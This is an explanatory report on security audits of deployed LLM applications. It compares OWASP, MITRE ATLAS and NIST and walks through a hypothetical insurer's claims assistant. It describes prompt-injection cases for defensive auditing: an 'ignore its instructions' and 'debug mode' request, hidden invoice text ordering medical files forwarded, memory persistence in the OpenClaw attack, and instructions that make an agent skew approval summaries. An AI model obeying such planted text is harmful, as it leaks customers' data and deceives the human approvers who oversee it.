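# Security frameworks and guardrail tools for auditing deployed LLM applications

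## What a deployed LLM application consists of and what a security audit asks

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues, one fragment of a word at a time. An LLM application is a product built around an LLM, such as a customer-service chatbot or an assistant that answers email. A security audit examines whether someone could get the product to disclose data, take actions or give answers that its owner never intended, and whether the owner's safeguards would prevent this. Auditors can use published catalogues of threats and controls, tools that attack the application automatically, and guardrails, which are filters that check the model's inputs and outputs.

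Much of auditing an LLM application is ordinary software security. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz et al., 2025) defines an LLM system as a set of software components that put a model to use, including a user interface, databases and modules that process input and output. The system inherits the weaknesses of those components. ChatGPT once leaked users' names, email addresses and payment addresses through a fault in its open-source software, without anyone having to trick the model. The model adds other weaknesses, most of which come from how it is connected to the other components.

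### The parts, and one request through them

As a hypothetical example, an insurer runs a claims assistant that customers write to by chat or email. The assistant reads policy documents and customers' emails, looks up claims in the insurer's database and sends messages in the insurer's name.

The claims assistant is built around a model that the insurer rents from an AI company and reaches over an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The insurer's developers place a system prompt before anything the customer writes. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a system prompt as application-specific instructions in the model's input. This one might tell the assistant to discuss only the customer's own claims, never promise a payout, and pass injury cases to a human. The insurer keeps its policy wordings in a document store. When a customer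 asks a question, the software searches the store and adds the best-matching passages to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

The assistant also has tools, which are functions that the surrounding software runs when the model calls them, such as searching the mailbox, fetching a claim or sending a message. Its memory holds notes from earlier conversations for use in later ones. The output display is where the answer appears, such as a chat window, an outgoing email or a claims handler's screen. It matters to an auditor because, as NIST points out, some applications insert a model's output into a web page or turn it into a command that runs without human supervision. The assistant also has guardrails. The component diagram in IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from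 a Singapore government agency, shows an input filter before the model and an output filter after it. The output filter may also check tool calls before they run.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path of a request into eight stages. For example, a customer might ask whether their insurer has approved a claim for a burst pipe.

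1. The message reaches the client, the ordinary code that coordinates everything else.
2. The client fetches the list of available tools.
3. The client joins the system prompt, the message and the tool list into one prompt and sends it to the model. Passages from the document store and notes from memory come in around this point.
4. The model returns text that proposes a tool call, here a lookup of the claim.
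5. The client runs the lookup.
6. The client adds the result to the prompt.
7. The model writes a reply.
8. The client delivers it.

The middle stages can repeat. An answer about the pipe may need the claim record, then the policy clause on water damage, then the plumber's last email. Two details matter for an audit. First, the model only produces text, and the client controls whether anything is sent or fetched in response, so a developer can put a rule in the client that applies regardless of what the model writes. Second, a filter that checks only the customer's message at stage 1 misses the plumber's email, which arrives at stage 5.

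### One context window for everything

A model's context window is the text it takes in before it responds. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies on the security of rented models, ranks the contents of the window by how much authority each should have. The developer's system prompt comes first, then the user's input, then text from documents, web pages and tools. Nothing in current models enforces this ranking, and all the text arrives as tokens in the same sequence.

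NIST likens this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison is dangerous because it misleads people about how to fix the flaw. Developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately so that it never executes the data. LLMs have no equivalent, so if a recruiter's software tells a model to score a CV and then pastes in the CV, a candidate can hide text in it telling the model to approve them, and the model may comply.

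As partial remedies, companies train models to prioritize the developer's instructions, and developers can mark outside text with tags. David C grants that such methods make attacks harder, but says they impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. He thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully fix the problem. He advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper that a stranger can talk into misusing its privileges, and limiting what it can do. He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between two developers: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

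Applying the rule strictly would make the claims assistant much less useful, because its purpose is to read a stranger's email and then use the insurer's systems. A looser version still helps. While a customer's email is in the context window, the client could restrict the lookup tool to that customer's claims and the message tool to that customer's address.

### What the claims assistant holds and where outside text gets in

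Because there is no boundary inside the model, the auditor needs to know which text an outsider can write and which assets that text could reach. The claims assistant's most sensitive assets are customers' personal data, including home addresses, bank details and medical reports. The policy documents are mostly public, so the main concern is keeping them correct. The system prompt may contain things the insurer would rather keep quiet, such as the claim size above which staff check for fraud. Other assets are the passwords and keys that the tools use, and the computing budget, which an attacker could spend. The assistant's authority to write to people as the insurer is also an asset, and the easiest one to forget. A fraudulent request for bank details is far more convincing when it comes from the company's real address.

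| Where text enters | Who can write it | Why an auditor might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Any customer | Few do; most testing starts here |
| Emails and attachments | Anyone who knows the address | A scanned image can carry faint text that software later extracts |
| Claim records | Customers, repairers, the other driver | The database is internal, but its free-text fields hold outsiders' words |
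| Document store | Anyone with upload rights, including brokers | Staff tend to trust it as reference material |
| Memory | Whoever took part in earlier conversations | The text resurfaces long after the conversation |
| Replies from outside services | The service, or anyone who compromises it | They look like data, and developers expect data |

*Artificial intelligence prompt injection*, from the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, lists assistants with access to email, files or business systems as exposed to prompt injection, along with products that answer questions over internal documents. The claims assistant fits both descriptions.

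### Three threats

The 2026 edition of the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of LLM risks, includes prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, and data and model poisoning, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Most of an LLM audit covers threats much like these.

Prompt manipulation covers injection and jailbreaks. Moia and colleagues note that researchers often use the two terms interchangeably. Prompt injection is text that makes a model act against its developer's intent. It is direct if the user types it, as when a customer tells the claims assistant to ignore its instructions, enter "debug mode" and print its hidden rules. It is indirect if the text arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result. For example, a repairer's invoice might contain an order, in white letters on a white background, to forward the claimant's file to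 an outside address. The claimant could ask about the invoice in good faith without seeing the order.

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce content that its safety rules forbid. For example, someone might ask the claims assistant to play a retired arsonist who explains how to make a house fire look accidental. The hidden instruction in the invoice doesn't break any content rule, because the assistant forwards files every day. A filter that looks for dangerous subject matter may therefore miss that instruction, even if it catches the arson prompt.

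Information leakage is the disclosure of personal data, secrets or hidden instructions to someone not entitled to them. It can happen without an attacker. For example, if the lookup tool searches all claims and two customers share a surname, one may ask about "my claim" and receive the other's medical report.

Poisoning means planting harmful data so that the system later misbehaves. NIST applies the term only to model training, while Zhang and colleagues also list "live data poisoning", in which an attacker tampers with user feedback or with content that a running application takes in. An auditor of the claims assistant needs the wider definition because the insurer trains no models but does maintain a document store and a memory. A broker with upload rights could add a false policy wording that sets the excess for flood damage at zero, and the assistant would quote it to every customer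 who asked. Poisoning overlaps with indirect injection when the planted text contains instructions. The false wording contains only a wrong fact, so a search for suspicious commands would not find it.

### Three rates

Auditors put numbers on these threats with three fractions:

- Attack success rate = attacks that achieve their goal ÷ attacks attempted
- Detection rate = harmful items that a guardrail flags ÷ all harmful items
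- False-positive rate = harmless items that a guardrail flags ÷ all harmless items

Suppose the insurer's auditor sends the assistant 200 emails, 50 with hidden instructions and 150 ordinary ones. The guardrail blocks 40 of the malicious emails, a detection rate of 80%, and 3 of the ordinary ones, a false-positive rate of 2%. Of the ten malicious emails that get through, the model follows the hidden instructions in six, so the attack success rate is 6 out of 50, or 12%. The detection rate measures the guardrail alone, while the attack success rate measures the whole application. At a false-positive rate of 2%, an insurer that receives 5,000 ordinary emails a day would hold up 100 of them.

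The attack success rate is the hardest of the three to interpret. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that rates from different tests often don't support the comparisons people make. The rate depends on which attacks the tester chose and on the judge, the person or program that decides what counts as success. In the insurer's case, one judge might count any forbidden message the assistant drafted, while another might count only those it sent. The rate also depends on the number of tries. If an attack works one time in ten and each try is independent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so two testers could accurately report 10% and 65% for the same attack on the same application.

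### Catalogues, standards, scanners and guardrails

Threat catalogues, control standards and scanners serve different purposes in an audit, and confusing them leads to false comfort. A threat catalogue, such as the OWASP list or MITRE ATLAS, describes what could go wrong. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) describes ATLAS as a knowledge base that sorts attacks by the attacker's goals and methods. A control standard sets out measures that the organisation ought to have in place and that someone can check are present and working. A scanner sends prepared attack prompts to the application and scores the replies, which shows whether those particular attacks work on it today.

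A guardrail runs in the live product and allows or blocks content on each request. An auditor mainly examines the guardrail itself, though its logs are also useful evidence. An insurer that has bought a guardrail still needs to find out whether it works. A clean scanner report is evidence only about the prompts in the scanner's collection. If all of them were entered through the chat window, the report doesn't show how the application handles invoices.

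### The application, the bare model and the rented part

The safety evaluations that AI companies publish for their models don't establish whether an application built on one is safe. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, which reports on a pilot that paired 17 organisations running AI applications with 16 testing firms, notes that much current testing concerns models rather than finished applications. Each connection to a company's data and processes adds a place where something can fail. A model that refuses every malicious prompt in its maker's tests will still return the wrong medical report if the lookup tool supplies it. Conversely, a model that is easy to manipulate may do little damage in a product with no tools and nothing secret in its context.

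IMDA does not recommend any public benchmark for data leakage, because the right test depends on which sensitive data the application can access. Its guidelines combine output testing, which treats the application as a closed box, with component testing, which examines its internal parts. Component testing can expose faults that output testing would miss, such as a document search that returned irrelevant passages even though the model answered correctly.

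The insurer can inspect most of its own product: the system prompt, the store, the tools, the memory, its guardrails and its logs. It cannot inspect the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour), the training data, the provider's own filters or any hidden instructions. The provider also chooses which version handles a given request. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found none that published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. All nine offered dated or versioned identifiers, but only five documented a way to fix an application to one version. Some names are aliases for whatever version is current. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" in continuous service from May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several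 times. A single rater scored the companies from public documents and ordinary API access. A large customer may learn more under contract, but the insurer would have to ask.

Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 audit of companies hosting Meta's Llama models, in which 11 of 31 endpoints gave outputs that differed statistically from those of the original weights. The auditors could make this comparison because Meta had released the weights. Customers of a closed model can only compare its current answers with earlier ones. None of the standards and regulations that Zhou and colleagues reviewed requires that customers be able to verify which model processed a request, so an auditor who only checks the items in a standard may never ask about it.

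The insurer's audit results therefore apply to one model identifier on one date. It makes sense to choose a dated version over an alias where the provider offers one, and to keep a fixed set of tests to rerun later. The insurer should also read the contract before scanning a rented model, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage outside evaluation.

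## Threat catalogues: the OWASP Top 10, MITRE ATLAS and the NIST attack taxonomy

Before testing the claims assistant, the insurer's auditor needs a list of ways it could fail. Three organisations publish widely used lists of this kind. OWASP, a non-profit that writes security guidance, ranks ten risks. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, catalogues attackers' methods in ATLAS. NIST classifies attacks by what the attacker wants and what the attacker can control. The three lists overlap considerably, but the same weakness can have a different name in each.

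### The ten OWASP risks

OWASP (2026) dates its current list of risks for LLM applications to 3 August 2026 and credits hundreds of AI security experts with developing it. The previous edition, labelled 2025, had the same ten risks, one under a different name, but eight of the ten have since changed position.

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | What it could mean for the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
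| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | An invoice contains a hidden order to forward a file |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | A customer receives someone else's medical report |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The assistant can delete claim records, though its job only requires reading them |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A software package that the insurer installs turns out to be malicious |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone has corrupted the data behind the rented model |
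| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | One email sets off hundreds of paid model calls |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | The assistant invents an exclusion, and a customer drops a valid claim |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | A customer extracts the claim size that triggers a fraud check |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | The document search returns passages from another client's files |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | A reply contains code that runs on a claims handler's screen |

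Embeddings, in the ninth entry, are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, which RAG systems use to find relevant passages.

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the new edition, calls excessive agency the biggest climb on the list, but it rose three places and unbounded consumption rose four. Improper output handling fell furthest, although OWASP widened the entry to cover more risks, including programs that automatically fetch any link in a model's output. An attacker can use such a program to steal data, because the link itself can contain the data. Advait Patel, a security engineer interviewed by ReversingLabs, attributes the fall to the other risks becoming more urgent. An auditor who tests only the top five would not check what happens to the assistant's replies once they reach a handler's screen.

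OWASP's entry on hidden context exposure, formerly called system prompt leakage, now also covers tool descriptions and retrieved policy text, which the model sees but the user doesn't. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover all of this context. According to SC Media, developers should also keep passwords out of it and never rely on it alone to enforce permissions. The insurer's fraud threshold would be safer in the client's code than in the system prompt.

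Auditors should also check which edition they are using. In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (2026), Eric, a practitioner, writes that OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest on 12 August, more than a week after the new edition appeared elsewhere on the site.

### How OWASP set the order

Earlier editions were based entirely on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, OWASP also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers to read the records, and that 6,639 records (86%) had enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project's leaders gave the vote more weight because they consider the list a consensus product and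 didn't want one noisy year of data to override that consensus.

The weights don't fully explain the order. Prompt injection came first in the vote, but on the incident data alone it would have fallen outside the top ten. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of each risk's two ranks, prompt injection would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti describes sensitive information disclosure as the one entry where vote and data fully agree. If it ranked second in both, its lower score of 2 would have put it first. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than ranks, such as vote totals in which prompt injection had a very large lead, or used its judgement at the end. Invicti gives the second kind of explanation, saying that prompt injection keeps first place mainly because of what OWASP calls a "defense effect".

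### Does good defence explain the missing injections?

OWASP discounts the low incident count because it believes defences keep the number down. "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database," it writes, in a passage that Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes. This could be true, in which case the low count wouldn't mean that teams could drop their defences. But a small risk would also produce few incidents, and a count of successful attacks isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

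If guardrail logs from many companies showed many blocked injections and few successful ones, that would support OWASP's explanation. If they showed few attempts, the risk may be smaller than practitioners think, at least for now. Researchers could also compare well-defended and poorly defended applications that do similar work. If OWASP's explanation is right, the poorly defended applications should have many more successful injections. If both groups had equally few, defences would be unlikely to be the reason.

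A third possibility is that the injections are in the data under other names. Eric describes a diagram in OWASP's document that arranges the ten risks in rings, with ways into the system on the outside, weaknesses that amplify an attack in the middle, and final impacts at the centre. A hidden instruction in an invoice that makes the assistant forward a medical file is an injection by its way in and a disclosure by its impact. If the classifiers gave each such incident a single label and chose the impact, they would undercount injections. Someone could test this by relabelling the incidents by how the attacker got in. *genai-incidents*, a public dataset, already lets users filter incidents by attack vector. Relabelling couldn't test the defence effect, though, because a list of incidents doesn't show how many attacks failed.

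Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them. If so, better detection by models probably isn't keeping the count low, which is a reason to doubt the simplest version of OWASP's argument. The count may instead be low because a fooled model is limited in what it can do. In that case, a company that gives its assistant more permissions can't expect the same low count.

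Invicti goes too far when it says low incident counts mean the defences are working. Still, the insurer has a good reason to rank injection first regardless of the count, because its assistant reads strangers' emails and can send messages. A company whose chatbot has no tools and answers questions from a public leaflet has much less reason to use the same ranking.

### Misinformation, the opposite case

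Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the practitioner vote but near the top in the incident data, and OWASP moved it up two places to seventh. The entry covers output that is wrong, incomplete or unsupported but credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated process or an agent's action. This can happen without an attacker. For example, the claims assistant could misread a policy clause and tell a customer that burst pipes aren't covered. It could also act on that error by closing the claim.

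Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, another vendor's commentary, suggests that security practitioners underrate failures that have no attacker because they are used to looking for one. That seems right, and it is a practical problem for audits, since a security team may assume that someone else is testing whether the answers are correct. The incident data can't support Mend.io's further conclusion that failures without an attacker are the most expensive, because the data count incidents and don't measure their cost.

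OWASP argues that the data understate injection, and they may also overstate misinformation. A vulnerability database mostly lists flaws in particular products, so wrong answers are more likely to come from the AI-harm database, and misinformation's rank may depend on how many records each source supplied. Wrong answers are also easier to notice than a successful injection, which may leave no visible trace. Even so, the gap between the vote and the data is wide enough that the insurer should test for wrong answers, whatever their correct rank.

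### MITRE ATLAS: attacks as sequences

The OWASP list gives an auditor ten headings, whereas ATLAS breaks an attack into steps. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. It has four main parts:

- **Tactics** are the attacker's goals at each stage, such as gaining access, staying in the system or getting data out.
- **Techniques** are the methods for reaching those goals. Prompt injection is one, with direct and indirect variants.
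- **Mitigations** are measures against particular techniques.
- **Case studies** describe real incidents, or researchers' exercises, as a series of techniques.

MITRE also gives techniques a maturity level. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise against a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it. The levels help an auditor with limited time, because they separate methods that attackers already use from ones that so far exist only in papers. They don't measure how common or damaging a technique is.

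ATLAS began with attacks on conventional machine learning, such as altering an image so that a classifier mislabels it. It has since expanded to cover agents, systems that plan and take actions through tools. In October 2025 MITRE and the security company Zenity added 14 techniques for agents and generative AI. These techniques include planting instructions in an agent's memory, changing its configuration, and using its tools to send data out. MITRE revises the catalogue often, so an audit report should state which release the audit used.

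OpenClaw shows how the mapping works. It is an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer, where it can read files and run commands. MITRE published an investigation of attacks on it in February 2026. In one of the cases, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer took lasting control of the agent through a web page. The steps fit ATLAS's tactics like this:

| Step in the OpenClaw attack | ATLAS tactic | Equivalent in the claims assistant |
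|---|---|---|
| The researchers hide instructions in a web page | Resource development | A fraudster hides instructions in an invoice |
| A user asks for a summary, and the agent obeys the page | Execution | A customer asks about the invoice, and the assistant obeys it |
| The agent downloads and runs a script | Execution | The assistant calls one of its tools |
| The script adds orders to a file that the agent rereads regularly | Persistence | The assistant saves the fraudster's orders in its memory |
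| The agent keeps checking the researchers' server for new orders | Command and control | The assistant treats the fraudster's later emails as orders |

Under the OWASP list, an auditor might record all this as a prompt injection made worse by excessive agency. The ATLAS version shows five places to look for a control. For example, a filter might catch the hidden text in the invoice. If it doesn't, the client could still block anything in an attachment from being saved to memory, which would end the attack at the fourth step. The third step would do less damage in the claims assistant, which can't run scripts, but the rest of the sequence could still apply.

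In the OpenClaw case, researchers showed that this route worked against one agent as its users ran it at the time. The demonstration does not show how often criminals try it.

### NIST: what the attacker wants and controls

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (AI 100-2) classifies attacks without ranking them. The 2025 edition first separates predictive AI, such as image classifiers, from generative AI, which includes LLMs. It then sorts attacks by stage (training or use) and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

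For generative AI, NIST distinguishes four goals an attacker may have: making the system unusable, making it give wrong output, extracting private information, and using it for something its makers forbid. An attacker of the claims assistant could flood it with requests that take a lot of computation, make it say something false about a policy, steal a medical report, or get advice on faking a house fire.

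Capabilities are more useful for planning an audit, because the auditor can assign them to actual people. Any customer has query access, the ability to send messages to the model, which is all that a direct prompt attack requires. Indirect prompt injection depends on what NIST calls resource control, the ability to alter material that the model will read later. Repairers who submit invoices and brokers who upload policy wordings have it. A third capability, control over training data, belongs to people the insurer will never meet, because it rents its model.

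The NIST taxonomy was written mainly to give researchers and standards bodies a common vocabulary. It covers agents only briefly, and auditors looking for worked examples of attacks to imitate will find more in ATLAS.

### The OWASP list for agents

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers models as components inside an application, while the agentic list covers models that take actions, use tools and memory, and affect other systems. OWASP states that neither list is complete without the other.

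The first six agentic risks are goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, supply chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, and poisoning of memory or context. Most of them extend risks on the LLM list. The last four add more:

- **Insecure communication between agents:** one agent accepts a message from another without checking who sent it or whether someone changed it.
- **Cascading failures:** in the words of CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, "one compromised decision propagates across connected agents and automations".
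- **Exploitation of human trust:** the agent controls what a person sees when asked to approve something.
- **Rogue agents:** an agent keeps acting outside its rules while appearing legitimate.

The insurer could most easily overlook the risk to human approval. Suppose a claims handler must approve every payment based on a summary that the assistant writes. A hidden instruction in an invoice could make the assistant omit the suspicious details. The handler would then approve the payment in good faith, and an auditor who checked only that a human approves each payment would find nothing wrong.

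Mend.io recommends deciding which of the two lists apply by asking of each AI component whether it can call tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can write to. The claims assistant calls tools, has a memory and writes to customers, so its auditor needs both lists. These questions are a better guide than CyberSaint's distinction, in which the LLM list governs what a model says and the agentic list governs what a system does. That distinction is too simple, because excessive agency, third on the LLM list, is entirely about what a system can do.

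### The three threats in each catalogue

The names for prompt manipulation, information leakage and poisoning vary between catalogues, and so do the boundaries.

| Threat | OWASP LLM list | OWASP agentic list | ATLAS | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt manipulation | Prompt injection | Goal hijacking | Separate techniques for prompt injection and jailbreaks | Direct prompting attacks; indirect prompt injection |
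| Information leakage | Sensitive information disclosure; hidden context exposure | Spread over several risks, such as tool misuse and privilege abuse | Techniques for data leakage, system prompt extraction and sending data out through tools | A goal (privacy compromise) that several attacks can serve |
| Poisoning | Data and model poisoning; vector and embedding weaknesses | Memory and context poisoning | Separate techniques for training data, RAG stores and agent memory | Attacks on training |

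The 2026 OWASP entry on prompt manipulation has moved closest to the insurer's situation. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a Japanese IT company, finds that OWASP has added a lot about agents to the entry. In one example, an attacker plants text in a trusted but low-privilege place, such as a support ticket, so that an employee's assistant reads it and acts with the employee's higher privileges. The free-text box on a claim form is such a place. The column finds no comparable additions to the entry on excessive agency, although it rose to third, and concludes that a long-expected risk has now materialised.

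ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy are both organised around attackers, so neither has an obvious place for accidental leaks, such as a mix-up between two customers who share a surname. OWASP's disclosure entry covers any exposure through an unauthorised channel, including accidental exposure. An auditor who built a test plan from ATLAS alone could miss such mix-ups, which are the most ordinary way for the claims assistant to leak data.

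"Poisoning" is the term that causes the most confusion. In ATLAS, the broker's false policy wording counts as poisoning a RAG store. In the OWASP list, it fits under poisoning or under vector and embedding weaknesses, which include tampering with retrieved material. It falls outside NIST's narrower definition of poisoning, where the closest description is an attack on the system's integrity through resource control. If the insurer's contract with a testing firm specifies only "poisoning tests", they should agree whether those tests include the document store.

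### What the lists leave to the auditor

OWASP presents its Top 10 as a guide to the most critical risks and includes attack scenarios and mitigations. The ranking is an average over many kinds of application, and the list can't serve as a test plan because it doesn't specify which inputs to send, how many times to try, or what result counts as a failure. ATLAS case studies provide more of the detail that a tester needs, but someone still has to adapt them to the application being tested, for example by replacing a web page and a script with an invoice and a message tool.

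Eric concludes from OWASP's ring diagram that attacks move inwards from an entry point and defenders should work outwards from the impact they can least tolerate, so no single order suits everyone. If the insurer decided that its worst outcome was the release of medical reports, it would trace every route to those reports, including ones through the ninth and tenth entries, before testing whether anyone can run up its computing bill.

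Eric also read the mitigations for all ten risks and found that six rely on the same measures: minimal permissions, authorisation checks outside the model, and checks on output before anything uses it. Of the other four, supply chain and poisoning risks require checks on where models and data come from, consumption requires spending limits, and misinformation requires verification of answers. This suggests grouping the tests by the control they examine, since one badly set permission could produce findings under several headings.

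Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the emphasis on restricting agents. He told ReversingLabs that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency", because a system needs freedom to find and repair its own faults. He adds that an agent's behaviour is new on every run, so nobody can approve it in advance. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, argues that the permissions around a model can be kept fixed even though its behaviour is unpredictable. Restricting the lookup tool to one customer's claims is an example. Hayes has the better argument for this application, since answering questions about a claim doesn't require the power to repair anything.

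Attacks that pass through several agents remain the hardest to plan for. The agentic list includes cascading failure, and ATLAS includes prompts that make a model copy them into its own output, which is one way for an attack to spread. But listing cascading failure doesn't show the auditor which combinations of agents to test. Suppose the insurer adds a second agent that pays claims and trusts notes from the first. Each agent might pass its own tests, the first because it cannot pay anyone and the second because no outsider can write to it. A fraudulent invoice containing a hidden instruction could still get paid if the first agent copied the instruction into a note. To find this flaw, the auditor has to submit such an invoice to the first agent and check what the second one pays.

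## From standards and control lists to an audit plan for one application

Besides a threat catalogue, the auditor needs requirements to judge whether the claims assistant passes or fails. Some are laws that a regulator can enforce. Others come from standards that an outside firm can certify a company against. Most are guidance that a company follows by choice or because a customer's contract requires it. None of them is specific to the insurer's lookup tool or its brokers, so someone has to translate them into a plan for this application.

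### Law

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets legal security requirements only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the summary in Zhou and colleagues' review of rented models, such a system must resist data poisoning, model poisoning, attacks on confidentiality and adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a model err. In insurance, the high-risk class includes AI that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health cover. An assistant that handles home and motor claims appears to fall outside this class, but the insurer would have to check again if the assistant began to influence health premiums.

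The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so the insurer's lawyers should confirm which date now applies. Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity and gives no figures, so an auditor can't derive a pass mark from it.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours. The Act has limited relevance here because it governs products and not how a company deploys an agent, as Constantin (2026) points out in *The hardest AI security problems*.

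### ISO standards

A company can seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI. Zhou and colleagues find that its controls address most security goals only at the organisational level. The insurer could earn the certificate by showing that it regularly assesses its AI risks and makes someone responsible for them, even if its lookup tool still returned the wrong medical report.

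The new ISO/IEC 27090 deals more directly with attacks. ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), an entry in the Serbian standards institute's catalogue, gives the publication date as 14 October 2026. The standard's stated aim is to provide information on AI-specific threats and how to detect and mitigate them. Because it is guidance, a supplier's claim to be "27090 certified" needs explaining.

According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a commentary from the consultancy IsecT, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, prompt injection and model theft, with about a page of advice on each. An annex maps attacks to the assets they endanger, which should help an auditor draft a plan. IsecT objects that the standard focuses on deliberate attacks and largely omits accidents, design flaws and insiders. An auditor who relied only on this standard, or only on ATLAS, could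 miss a mix-up between two customers.

The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 has been available since January 2026. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* says it contains 13 principles and requirements covering AI systems from secure design to end of life, and that it addresses threats including indirect prompt injection.

### NIST's framework and its unfinished overlays

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing applies across the organisation, while the other three can apply to a single system. For the claims assistant, mapping would include working out who can write to it, measuring would include the attack tests, and managing would mean deciding what to fix. In July 2024 NIST added a generative AI profile, AI 600-1, which lists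 risks specific to that technology and suggested actions. NIST's web page for the project, *AI Risk Management Framework*, states that version 1.0 is under revision.

NIST is also preparing control overlays, including a proposed one for assistants built on LLMs, that would suit an auditor better. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for information systems in general, to one kind of system. However, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025), a project page last updated in October 2026, offers only a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, so the insurer has no LLM overlay to audit against yet. It may also have trouble finding one when it appears, because NIST renamed the project in October after an executive order told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", and older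 documents keep the name COSAiS.

### Lists written for checking

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the AI Controls Matrix. Its first version, from July 2025, contains 243 control objectives in 18 domains. Companies can voluntarily use the matrix to assess themselves. It is useful to a company that rents its model because it marks which party is responsible for each control, such as the model's provider or the business that builds the application.

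Besides its Top 10 lists, OWASP has three relevant projects, including the *AI Exchange* and the AI Testing Guide. The Exchange is 384 pages of free guidance on threats, controls and testing. OWASP states that it shaped both ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the EU AI Act, so an insurer that hasn't bought the ISO document can read much related material for free. The AI Testing Guide supplies tests. Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* dates version 1.0 to November 2025 and describes four layers of testing: application, model, data and infrastructure. OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project, its label for early-stage projects.

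The third project, the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), is the best source for the wording of controls. According to OWASP's *Preface*, a requirement is included only if someone can objectively check it "through testing, inspection, or audit". OWASP excludes aspirations, and it also excludes general application security, so the insurer still needs an ordinary software standard for faults like the one that exposed ChatGPT users' payment addresses. The project's repository, OWASP's *AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, contains a locked version 1.0 and a version 1.01 in progress. An auditor who cites a requirement by number should also give the version, since the numbering could change.

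AISVS and the testing guide are a better starting point than ISO/IEC 42001 for auditing one application. The ISO certificate may still matter commercially, because a large customer can ask for it in a contract, while few customers will ask to see injection test results.

### Sector guidance: payment cards

An industry's own guidance can be more direct than a general standard because its writers know which data is at stake. In October 2026, the PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for card payments, published advice on AI systems. *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the advice is not binding and that existing PCI requirements take precedence. The advice would be relevant to the insurer if the assistant handled customers' card details.

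The Council advises against combining three things in one AI system: access to sensitive data, communication with the outside world, and unrestricted input from untrusted sources. The claims assistant has all three. If a job needs all three, the Council recommends dividing it among agents with different permissions. One of the insurer's agents could read incoming emails without access to any files, and another could fetch files without reading emails. This only helps if the second agent treats notes from the first as untrusted.

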